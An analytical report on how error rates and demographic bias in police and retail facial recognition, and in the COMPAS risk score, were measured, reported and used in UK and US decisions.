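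In one-to-one comparisons, false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100, depending on the algorithm. The rates were generally highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms from Chinese developers did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that training images affect accuracy. Women had more false positives than men, though this gap was smaller than the regional one. False negative rates varied much less between groups, usually by a factor of less than three.

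In one-to-many searches, NIST detected no demographic difference in false positives for some algorithms, including ones from NEC and Idemia. NEC's was among the most accurate in the study. A buyer in 2019 could therefore choose an accurate algorithm without large demographic gaps, but had to check the results by group to identify one.

Large gaps remain in more recent results. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from a company that sells face comparison software, cites a figure from the Federation of American Scientists that in March 2025 the best system available wrongly matched West African women over 65 at 358 times its rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. The figure compares two narrow groups, apparently the extremes, so it is not evidence that the gaps have grown since 2019. The ratio also doesn't show how high either rate is. If the men's rate were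 one in a million, the women's would be about one in 2,800, which would rarely matter at a passport gate but would matter a great deal in a search of millions of photographs.

### The test of Britain's police database

British police share about 19 million custody photographs through the Police National Database and can search them by face. They run around 25,000 face searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The ministry added face search in 2013 and upgraded it in 2021. The algorithm comes from the German company Cognitec.

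Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that Home Office tests in 2022, soon after the upgrade, found seven times as many correct matches as before. The first warning came from the same tests, which also found more false positives for women than for men and performance that varied between racial groups. In winter 2023 the Home Office commissioned an independent test from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's counterpart to NIST, while working to increase the number of searches significantly.

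The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test that used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The laboratory put one custody-style reference picture of each volunteer into a database with about 180,000 real custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police, split evenly between Asian, Black and white men and women. It used the volunteers' other pictures as probes in 3,513 mated searches. For the 3,914 non-mated searches, it left the volunteer's reference picture out of the database.

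With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 mated searches and second in two more. It could not process the picture in the remaining search. This 99.9% accuracy left almost no room for differences between groups. Differences appeared in the non-mated searches once the laboratory applied a threshold.

| Threshold | Correct match returned, all | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
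|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At 0.8, the rate for Black men was only 0.4%, so a breakdown by ethnicity alone would have hidden the group with the worst results. The rate was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%).

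Wilding and Boffey write that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at certain settings. This matches the rates of 9.9% and 0.1% at the 0.8 setting. The gap is far too large to be chance, but the ratio is very imprecise because the rate for all white volunteers appears to come from a single false positive in roughly 1,600 searches. One more would have halved the ratio.

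Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated false positives in the test, but the rate of missed matches then differed by race. At that threshold, the algorithm found 97.9% of Asian volunteers, 91.3% of white ones and 86.9% of Black ones. A threshold of 0.85 looks like the best compromise on these pictures, since it avoids more than 90% of the false positives at 0.8 and loses only 1.6 percentage points of correct matches.

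Suppose 30% of the people police search for are in the database. Given these rates, a search that returned anyone at a threshold of 0.8 would include the right person about 94% of the time. At 0.7, the figure would be 57% overall, 84% for white men and 37% for Black women.

### Who ends up on the list

A false match affects somebody whose custody photograph is in the database and who may become a suspect. The National Physical Laboratory points out that it does not directly affect the unknown person in the probe image. The wrong candidates mostly belong to the same demographic group as the person police are looking for, so a group's risk depends on whom police search for as well as on the algorithm.

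The laboratory estimated the combined effect by weighting its non-mated searches to match police arrest figures. With a threshold of 0.7, Black women would make up 9% of the top candidates but account for about 1% of those arrests. Asian men would make up 27% of the candidates and 7% of the arrests, and white men 29% of the candidates and 69% of the arrests. These are rough projections because the test database, unlike the real one, held equal numbers from each group.

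A threshold can make the relative imbalance between groups worse while reducing everyone's risk. When the laboratory gave each group equal weight and applied no threshold, Black women were the top candidate in 20% of non-mated searches and white men in 13%. At a threshold of 0.7, only 34% of those searches returned a candidate. Black women made up 37% of the top candidates returned, and white men made up 4%. A Black woman was therefore the top candidate in about 13% of all non-mated searches, down from 20%, and a white man in about 1%, down from 13%. Anyone who looked only at each group's share of the returned candidates would wrongly conclude that the threshold had harmed Black women.

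### The limits of the test

The probes were much better than most pictures from a crime scene. Volunteers had posed for them, all were in focus with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and none came from a security camera. The dataset also dates from a single collection in 2022, while a custody photograph may be many years old. The laboratory warns that picture quality can shift the scores, so police may need a different threshold for their images.

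The test database was also about 1% of the size of the real one. If comparisons were independent, the false positive rate of 0.2% at a threshold of 0.85 would rise to about 19% with 19 million photographs. The real increase is probably smaller, because false matches tend to involve the same few faces and the real database has a different mix of people. Still, police could get false positives at a threshold of 0.9, even though the test produced none. If the true rate were one in 2,000, there would be a fair chance of seeing no false positives in 3,914 searches.

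The volunteers included only 60 Black women and 51 Black men, and the main comparisons covered three broad ethnic groups. The laboratory also did not test the officers who review the candidates, so its error rates are for the software, not for police investigations.

### The reversed threshold

Home Office minister Sarah Jones (2026) told Parliament in a written answer, *Police*, that the laboratory had shared draft findings of possible bias with the Home Office in March 2024. She said that ministers first heard of the possible bias in October 2024 and that the final report arrived in April 2025.

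Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, according to documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates Britain's forces. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned potential matches had fallen from 56% to 14%.

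The council acknowledged in its documents that the change reduced bias by race, age and gender, but said it "had a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces had complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit".

The large fall from 56% to 14% does not measure how many criminals the police failed to identify. The Home Office uses "potential match" to mean a candidate returned by the database, before a trained operator has checked it. The 56% therefore includes searches that returned only the wrong people, and the higher threshold was meant to remove those results.

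Judging by the laboratory's figures, most of the lost leads could have been wrong. Even at 0.9, the algorithm kept 92% of correct matches. After the change, 14 searches in every 100 still returned somebody, down from 56. If the algorithm did as well on police pictures, at most about 15 of those 56 searches would have returned the right person, because 92% of 15 is about 14. At least 41 would have returned only wrong candidates.

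But police pictures are worse, and a blurred image of the right person may score well below 0.9. So many of the lost leads could have been genuine, which would make the forces' complaint reasonable. Counting how many searches in a sample led to a confirmed identification at each setting would have shown which explanation was right, but the council's published figures don't include such a count.

Police chiefs changed the setting after one measurement and changed it back after a second, which counted leads whether or not they were right. The chiefs' own documents give the reasons for the changes, which makes this unusually good evidence that a number shaped a decision.

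The council could also have tried a threshold between the two settings, or the Home Office could have updated the software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the police database ran version 5.5 when the current version was 5.9. A Cognitec manager told the trade publication that upgrades since 5.5 had improved accuracy and significantly reduced bias. Cognitec has an interest in making that claim, but a buyer could have tested it.

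In the first half of 2025, the police inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective face recognition, as reported in Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. The inspectorate recommended that forces search the national database before closing any investigation in which they had a suitable image.

### "Over 99%"

The Home Office published the laboratory's report in December 2025, along with its own summary. It wrote that, at the setting police used, the algorithm would return a match in over 99% of searches "if the true match to the probe was in the gallery". It added that "in a limited set of circumstances" the algorithm was more likely to incorrectly include some demographic groups. The summary linked to the full report but gave no false positive rate for any group.

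The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. Judging by the 99% figure, it was probably 0.8 or lower, because the correct match rate in the laboratory's table is 97.4% at 0.85 and reaches 99.0% only at 0.8. The laboratory found large gaps in false positives at those same settings.

The Home Office's sentence was accurate and gave the condition under which the figure applied. A reader would be wrong to conclude from it that 99% of the people the software suggests are the right ones, or that the software finds 99% of suspects from security camera footage. The figure cannot have influenced the October 2024 decision, which came 14 months earlier. The Home Office used it to explain a system already in service.

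The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the bias only the week before it responded, about 20 months after the Home Office received the draft findings. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing that we had not previously been told", given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and police. The association of elected commissioners who oversee local forces also criticised the deployment of the technology without adequate safeguards (APCC, 2025).

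The Home Office's main defence was human review. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer checks any match the operator accepts, and police must find other evidence before they act. The department said that these safeguards predated the test and that the technology helped to catch serious criminals. By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from searches of the national database.

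Two reviewers should catch many false matches, and errors matter less in a list of leads than in an automatic decision. But the software picks the most similar faces out of millions, so the wrong candidates are likely to resemble the suspect and be harder for reviewers to rule out. The lack of reported wrongful arrests is also weak evidence, since nobody knows how many people police questioned after a false match. Britain had asked the laboratory to measure the software but had no comparable measurement of the reviewers.

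### The replacement

By the time the Home Office published the results, it had bought a new algorithm from the French company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test of this algorithm on the same pictures. At thresholds from 3052 to 3981 on Idemia's scale, the algorithm found the right person in every mated search and returned nobody in the non-mated ones.

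Accuracy differed between demographic groups at thresholds outside that range. At a lower threshold, 5% of searches for people who were not in the database wrongly returned a match. That rate was 8.2% for people in their twenties and 2.8% for those over 41, but the laboratory reported no significant difference by ethnicity. At a much higher threshold, the algorithm found 97.4% of Asian volunteers and 92.5% of Black volunteers.

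The new algorithm is a clear improvement on Cognitec's version 5.5, which had no setting that combined perfect detection with no false positives. But a perfect score also means that the pictures were too easy to show where the new algorithm starts to fail. The safe range of settings may be narrower, or may not exist, for poor images in a much larger database. The Home Office summary said that the algorithm "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation". Its spokesperson left out the qualification about settings and told Wilding and Boffey that the algorithm "has no statistically significant bias".

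The department had planned to have the new algorithm in operation in 2026. On 25 March 2026, Jones told Parliament that police would test the new service "in the coming months" and that the results would inform decisions about introducing it. It is unclear whether the algorithm has since replaced Cognitec's. Jones also said that the Home Office issues no guidance on thresholds. A chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on behalf of the police chiefs' council, weighing fairness against the need to find true matches. The council, which made the 2024 decision, will therefore also be responsible for the new software's threshold.

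### The inspection

The Home Office had also asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services to examine how police used retrospective searches and whether the bias had affected anyone. The inspectorate published its findings in November 2026. According to CaraComp, police ran 291,341 such searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match.

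The 74% includes wrong candidates, so it is not a success rate. It still suggests that the stricter 2024 setting, which had produced possible matches in only 14% of searches, was not back in use. The inspectorate's total is close to the number of searches the Home Office reported for the national database alone. A different mix of pictures could explain part of the difference between the two percentages, but hardly all of it.

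The inspectors found that in some cases officers had placed "excessive reliance on potential matches without carrying out sufficient checks". This weakens the Home Office's defence, which depended on those checks, though "some cases" does not show how common the problem was. The inspectors also found that police did not always record their use of the software. Without a record, a person who became a suspect because of a false match may never find out, and an inspector cannot count the case, so the lack of reported wrongful arrests is even less reassuring than it seemed in 2025. Forces had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, which left the people in them at risk of a false match.

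In August, Muncaster (2026) reported in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* that the ICO had pressed forces that use face recognition to improve how they manage data. On 4 November, the government announced in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) that it intends to legislate for police use of the technology. The plan includes a new independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards.

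## Records of police and shop use of face recognition

Laboratory testers know who is in every picture, but police filming a street learn whether the software was right only when an officer stops someone and checks. Most field records concern live face recognition, in which software compares passers-by with a watchlist and alerts nearby officers when a face scores above the threshold. An officer then looks at the two pictures and decides whether to stop the person.

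### One trial, several error rates

London's Metropolitan Police ran ten trial deployments of face recognition between 2016 and 2019. The force calculated an error rate of about one in 1,000 by dividing its false alerts by all the faces the cameras had scanned. Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*, instead calculated the share of alerts that were correct. They observed the last six deployments from the control rooms and could confirm only eight of 42 alerts as correct, or 19%.

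The software flagged 45 people in those six deployments. Three were flagged before the street teams were in place, which left 42 cases. Officers dismissed 16 matches as not credible. They tried to stop the other 26 people and lost four of them, usually in a crowd. Identity checks on the remaining 22 showed that eight matches were correct and 14 were wrong. Several different error rates can be calculated from these counts.

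| What the rate measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts among all faces scanned (the Met's method) | about 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Alerts that officers judged to be wrong | 16 / 42 | 38% |
| Stops in which officers had the wrong person | 14 / 22 | 64% |
| Alerts that nobody confirmed as correct | 34 / 42 | 81% |

The first rate measures how likely the cameras are to flag someone who isn't wanted, but it doesn't show how far an officer should trust an alert.

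The 81% figure made the headlines but is the easiest to misread. *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019) reported that four out of five people identified as possible suspects were innocent. Fussey and Murray had warned against that reading, because nobody checked the identity of 20 of the 42 people. If officers were right to dismiss 16 of those 20, between 19% and 29% of the alerts were correct, depending on how many of the other four, who got away, were correct matches. The Met called Fussey and Murray's report negative and unbalanced, although it had seen a draft and declined to reply.

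The 64% is more troubling because it covers the software and the reviewing officers together. In each of those cases, officers had compared the pictures and found the match credible. The estimate is rough because there were only 22 stops, and the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 80%. Even 40% would be a poor result for human review, which was also the Home Office's main defence of searches of the national police database.

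In January 2020 the Met announced that it would start using face recognition in regular operations. It said the system had spotted 70% of wanted people who walked past and had raised a false alert for one person in 1,000. The Met could estimate the 70% figure because it had put pictures of its own staff and others involved in the trials on a second watchlist. It chose to defend its decision by giving false alerts as a share of people, but the announcement does not show whether a worse figure would have changed that decision.

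The first four deployments, which Fussey and Murray did not observe, had gone worse. They produced 104 alerts, mostly with an older algorithm, and 96 of these came at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2017. The Met later said that it had correctly identified ten watchlisted people in its trials, in an answer republished by Parallel Parliament, a website that tracks parliamentary questions. If eight of the ten came from the last six deployments, only two of the first 104 alerts were correct.

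South Wales Police had a similar result on a larger scale. At the Champions League final in Cardiff in June 2017, its cameras raised 2,470 alerts, of which 173 (7%) were correct and 2,297 were false. The force blamed poor pictures from other organisations, including UEFA, which runs European football, and said it had arrested nobody because of a false alert. About 170,000 people came to the city for the match. If the cameras scanned each of them once, they wrongly flagged about one in 74, which is a poor result even by the Met's measure of false alerts as a share of all faces scanned.

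### The Met's current figures

The Met's system is now far better by either method. Between September 2024 and September 2025 it scanned more than three million faces. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts were true and led to 962 arrests.

| | Last six trial deployments | September 2024 to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts per face scanned | about 0.1% | 0.0003% |
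| Alerts confirmed as correct | 19% | 99.5% |

More wanted people walking past the cameras would explain only a little of this rise in the share of correct alerts. Judging by the Met's trial error rate, the cameras scanned something like 34,000 faces in the last six trials, and roughly one face in 4,000 led to a confirmed match. The rate is now about one in 1,500. Confirmed matches have therefore become perhaps three times as common per face, while false alerts have become about 300 times rarer.

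The Met changed both its cameras and its algorithm during the trials. *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) reports that the force now uses a threshold of at least 0.6, and typically 0.64. The local news site South East Londoner reports that false alerts fell from 87.5% of all alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The 2020 figure is unreliable because it matches a single deployment, at Oxford Circus in February 2020, for which the campaign group Big Brother Watch lists seven false alerts and one genuine one among 8,600 faces.

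Neither rate includes the wanted people whom the cameras miss. Counter Terror Business' *Research investigates use of Live Facial Recognition in Met* reported that the Met's algorithm found 89% of the people on the list in a laboratory test at a threshold of 0.6. A system can also have a low false alert rate and achieve very little. According to Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, rail police in London spent £320,000 on a trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces. The trial produced one false match, a lower rate per face than the Met's, and did not lead directly to any arrests.

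The Met's two headline figures also do not show who was wrongly flagged. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reported that eight of the ten people the system wrongly flagged were Black. The Met replied that the sample was very small and that any demographic imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether the imbalance is significant depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. If 40% were, eight or more of the ten would be Black by chance about once in 80 times, and if half were, about once in 18.

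About one Londoner in seven is Black, but the Met often deploys the cameras in areas where the share is higher. It also deletes the data of people who do not match, so outsiders cannot tell from its records whether this explains the imbalance. A watchlist with many Black faces could also produce some of it. Eight people out of three million is a tiny number, and the Met is right that ten cases are weak evidence about an algorithm, but that also makes them weak evidence that it treats everyone alike.

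### What happens after an alert

Officers did not stop four of the ten people and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*. No false alert led to an arrest.

A wrongful stop can be serious without ending in arrest. In February 2024, before the period that these figures cover, the system wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, to his brother, who was on the watchlist. South East Londoner reports that officers held Thompson for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents. His case would count as one false alert, the same as a case in which the officer glanced at the screen and did nothing.

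Some people also have reason to object to being stopped after a correct match. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, Garbett (2026) found that, of the people police stopped after an alert in 2025, they arrested 1,130 and took no further action against 925. Garbett, a Green Party politician who wants the Met to stop using the technology, presents the 925 as people police inconvenienced for nothing.

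That goes too far, because the watchlists include sex offenders and others under court orders, and an officer may stop one of them to check that they are complying. But some correct matches lead to stops that should not have happened. During the trials, Fussey and Murray saw officers use an out-of-date watchlist and stop people over serious offences that the courts had already dealt with. The software had recognised the right person, so the stop would not count as a mistake with either denominator. Such cases are hard to count because, as London's mayor told Garbett, police need not record that they have stopped and spoken to someone.

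### The duty to check for bias

Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, believed that South Wales Police had scanned his face at a peaceful protest against the arms trade and while he was Christmas shopping, according to the AI Now Institute (2023). He took the force to court, and in August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force's use of face recognition was unlawful. The judges found that the rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where, and that the force's data protection assessment was deficient.

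The judges also found that South Wales Police had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their actions may affect people of different races and sexes. The force had never checked the software for unacceptable bias, either itself or through an independent tester. An expert witness could not check either, because the manufacturer kept the details of its training data secret. The judges accepted that a company might have commercial reasons for secrecy, but held that these did not release the force from its own duty, which it could not delegate.

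The force had offered its own records as reassurance. An officer had checked the race and sex of the people in its alerts and seen no sign of bias. The judges pointed out that such a check also requires the race and sex of everyone the cameras had scanned, data the force deleted almost at once to protect privacy. An independent test would have avoided this problem. The court concluded that the police did not know whether the software was biased, and made no finding that it was.

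The Met recorded volunteers walking past its cameras in London and Cardiff for such a test in 2022. The National Physical Laboratory then found no significant differences between groups at a threshold of 0.6 or above.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, brought the second major court challenge. In April 2026 the High Court upheld the Met's policy. The judges wrote that the risk of racial discrimination "was no more than faintly asserted", according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. Page explains in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the court had to decide whether the policy was clear and foreseeable enough to justify interfering with people's rights, so its ruling was not a finding about how often the software makes mistakes or which people it misidentifies.

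### The pause in Essex

Essex Police bought a different system, made by Corsight. The force had reported one false alert in more than 383,000 match attempts. It also said that it would set the threshold at 0.6 or above so that false alerts would be equally rare in every group. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that Big Brother Watch noticed this threshold came from the laboratory's test of the Met's software, which is made by the Japanese company NEC. Each company uses its own scale, so the test of NEC's software did not show that the same threshold would make Corsight's equally fair.

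Essex Police's list of deployments stops at the 77th, on 26 August 2025. The force had paused its use of face recognition after one of two studies it commissioned suggested that the system was better at recognising some groups than others. The second study found no statistically relevant bias. The force worked with the software provider on an update and sought further tests. The public learned of the pause in March 2026, when the data protection regulator published an audit.

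Researchers at the University of Cambridge carried out three studies for the force between January and June 2025. In one, paid actors took the place of wanted people. At the operational threshold of 55, the system recognised 50.7% of those on the watchlist, and false alerts were extremely rare. It recognised men more often than women, and Black participants more often than those from other ethnic groups.

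The rate of one false alert in 383,000 attempts had not shown this. When the software misses someone on the watchlist, it produces no alert to record. Police can find out how many people they miss only if they know who walked past, so both the Met and Essex needed stand-ins.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives a much higher figure for the same threshold. The software recognised volunteers on 89% of their walks past the cameras. Several differences between the tests could explain the gap:

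- The laboratory ran the software on the Met's 2022 recordings, so the result does not cover Essex's own cameras or the places where it used them.
- All five recording days were bright and sunny, and the organisers had told the volunteers not to look down at their phones as they walked towards the camera.
- The watchlist pictures were custody-style portraits from the same day as the recordings, not old custody photographs.
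- Essex had sought a software update after the first results, so the two tests may have covered different versions.

Nobody has published a test that separates these causes. Conditions matter, because the laboratory's results ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another in Piccadilly Circus. But a nine-point spread does not by itself explain the gap between 89% and 51%. Essex should treat the laboratory's figure as a measure of what the software can do in good conditions.

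The two tests disagree less about differences between groups than their conclusions suggest. The laboratory also found that the software recognised men slightly more often than women, and Black men (94%) more often than white men (86%). It classed these differences as statistically insignificant, meaning that chance could have produced them. The Cambridge result makes chance a less convincing explanation, at least for the higher rate among Black men. If the difference is real, a wanted Black man is more likely to be caught than a wanted white man.

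The laboratory's reassurance about false alerts also rests on very few cases. At a threshold of 55, there were seven false alerts from three people: a Black woman, a Black man and an Asian man. The laboratory acknowledges that this is too few to reveal a difference between groups. At lower thresholds, which produced more false alerts, the differences between groups were significant.

| Threshold | False alerts | People falsely flagged | Rate, Black women | Rate, white women | Rate, white men |
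|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 7 | 3 | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 21 | 10 | 2.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 45 | 48 | 27 | 5.0% | 0% | 0.2% |

These rates are for a watchlist of 180,000 pictures, far more than police use in the street. The laboratory divided them by ten to estimate the rates for a watchlist of 18,000, which gives one false alert in 5,700 passes at a threshold of 55. At 50, the estimate for Black women is about one in 375, above the limit of one in 1,000 suggested in police guidance. The laboratory therefore considers the software equitable at 55 but not at 50 with a watchlist of 18,000. With 1,800 pictures, the software would meet the laboratory's standard at both thresholds.

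Essex Police said in March 2026 that it had revised its procedures and was confident it could resume using face recognition. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, reported in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) that practice still differs between forces. He also asked who would decide, under the government's planned law, whether a particular use of the technology works.

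### Wrongful arrests in Detroit

The best-documented failures in the United States come from searches after a crime. In October 2018 somebody stole five watches from a shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police ran a face from the shop's security video against a database of 49 million pictures, and the results included an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams. Detroit police put the photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor, who picked Williams. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams, who had not committed the theft, outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters. They held him for about 30 hours.

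The state police had marked the search result as an investigative lead, not grounds for arrest. The line-up was supposed to supply the missing evidence, but the contractor had seen the thief only in the video, so the contractor's choice just confirmed a resemblance that the software had already found.

In June 2020 Detroit's police chief, James Craig, said that face recognition software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if officers relied on it alone. He offered this as a reason for human review and cited no study. The figure is plausible if it describes candidate lists, since at most one person on each list can be the right one. If the department believed the figure, it had strong reason to measure how well its detectives ruled out the wrong candidates.

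Face searches also led Detroit police to arrest two innocent people, Michael Oliver in 2019 and Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, in 2023. In June 2024 the city settled Williams's lawsuit for $300,000 and changed its rules. Police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a face search, or on a line-up that follows directly from one. They need independent evidence linking the person to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers on the technology's higher error rates for people of colour and to audit every case since 2017 in which police used a face search to obtain an arrest warrant.

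Calculating an error rate would require the number of searches and the outcome of each, not just the three wrongful arrests. Three is also a minimum, since some suspects never learn of the face recognition search and an innocent person without an alibi may plead guilty. Williams found out because a detective remarked that the computer must have got it wrong.

All three people are Black, as are nearly four in five Detroit residents. If wrongful arrests were spread evenly over the population, three arrests would all be of Black people about half the time, so laboratory tests are much better evidence of a racial difference. The Williams case is valuable because it exposes a fault in the line-up, a step that no test of the software would have covered.

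### Rite Aid

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition in hundreds of shops from 2012 to 2020. The software compared customers with pictures of people staff had suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct, and sent alerts to employees' phones. Employees followed customers around the shop, searched them, told them to leave or called the police.

Rite Aid had no accuracy figure at all for its face recognition software. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought a case against the company in December 2023. According to the complaint, Rite Aid did not test the software's accuracy before installing it or ask whether the vendor had. One vendor's contract expressly disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. Once the system was running, Rite Aid also failed to track false alerts or what employees did in response to them. Many of the stored pictures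 were poor-quality images from security cameras or employees' phones.

The FTC could still show that many alerts were wrong, because some were physically impossible. Within five days, the picture of one person set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops from New York to Seattle. The complaint describes thousands of false alerts, including one that led employees to stop and search an 11-year-old girl. It also alleges that false alerts were more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods than in mainly white ones. The impossible alerts give a minimum number of errors, but the overall rate remains unknown because a plausible false match would have left no record of the error unless the customer complained.

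Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said they concerned a pilot programme in a limited number of shops, which it had ended more than three years earlier. It agreed to a settlement that bars it from using face recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the pictures it had collected and any algorithms developed from them. If it later adopts another automated biometric surveillance system, it must test the system for accuracy and bias before use and regularly afterwards, and stop using it if it cannot control the risks to customers.

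## Court records and the dispute over COMPAS

Rite Aid kept no count of its false alerts, and police forces seldom learn whom their cameras missed. Criminal risk scores are easier to check because courts and jails record new arrests, and anyone who obtains the scores can compare them with those records. Journalists did this for COMPAS in 2016 and concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, examined the same data and concluded that the score was not biased against them.

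### The evidence for the score

Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections departments place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment. Its scores come from 137 questions, according to ProPublica, the investigative newsroom that published the 2016 analysis. Each report shows the risk of pretrial misconduct, any new offence and a new violent offence. Scores up to four out of ten count as low, five to seven as medium and eight or more as high. The scale only ranks a defendant against a reference group, so a score of eight does not mean an 80% chance of reoffending. Northpointe does not disclose the weights used to calculate the scores.

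The usual evidence for COMPAS was its AUC. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* notes that Northpointe's own study reported an AUC of 0.68 overall, 0.69 for white defendants and 0.67 for Black defendants. The study also cited a rule of thumb that 0.70 or more is satisfactory and 0.60 to 0.70 is "low to moderate", so COMPAS fell slightly short of the standard its developer chose.

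In this dispute, a recidivist is someone who was arrested again, usually within two years. COMPAS has an AUC of about 0.7, which means it ranks defendants clearly better than chance, but the AUC doesn't show how many of the high scores are wrong or who gets them.

### Loomis

Judges in some states also see COMPAS scores at sentencing. Eric Loomis objected to this in the Wisconsin Supreme Court case *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. His presentence report contained high COMPAS scores on all three scales, along with a warning that such scores "are not intended to determine the severity of the sentence" or whether someone goes to prison. The judge still cited the risk assessment, the seriousness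 of the crime and Loomis's history when ruling out probation, and imposed a sentence that included six years of confinement.

Loomis argued that a defendant cannot check the accuracy of a secret formula. The supreme court looked at the research and found it mixed:

- A New York study found that the recidivism scale had "satisfactory predictive accuracy".
- A 2007 review for California's prisons found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted recidivism there. A 2010 study of the same prison system put the general scale at 0.70, the conventional standard, and the violence scale below it.
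- A guide for courts summarised several studies with results from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.73.

Wisconsin's corrections department chose COMPAS for the whole state in 2012, but four years later the state had not completed a validation study on its own population.

The justices wrote that they were "not in a position to evaluate or opine on" the reliability of this research. In July 2016 they upheld the sentence and allowed judges to keep considering COMPAS, within limits. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can be safely supervised in the community. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Presentence reports must carry warnings, including that the formula is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups and not individuals, and that some studies have raised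 questions about how COMPAS classifies minority offenders. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote in a separate opinion that a judge may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it.

The court put less weight on the favourable AUCs than on the trial judge's later statement that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. This statement is fairly weak evidence, because the judge was defending an earlier decision and had cited the score when making it.

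The court also struggled to understand the tool. Justice Shirley Abrahamson's opinion gives the New York result as "71% accuracy", but it was probably an AUC of 0.71, which is not the share of people a tool classifies correctly. When the justices asked how COMPAS worked, the lawyers on both sides had few answers. When the court turned down Northpointe's offer of a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, Abrahamson dissented, writing that "the court needed all the help it could get."

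Northpointe, now trading as equivant, announced in its *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* that the court had affirmed the use of COMPAS in sentencing, and quoted the condition that judges observe the limitations.

### ProPublica's error rates

The justices mentioned an analysis that ProPublica had published seven weeks earlier. ProPublica had used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, assessed in 2013 and 2014. It kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial, because Broward used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release. The journalists searched court records up to April 2016 for the same names and dates of birth. They checked 400 cases at random and found errors in 3.75% of them.

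ProPublica counted people as recidivists if they went to jail on a new charge within two years of their assessment. This followed Northpointe's description of what the score predicts. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date did not count. ProPublica treated both medium and high scores as predictions of recidivism, because Northpointe's guide says supervision agencies take more interest in them than in low scores. The error rates cover 7,214 people, of whom 6,150 were Black or white.

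| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 67% |

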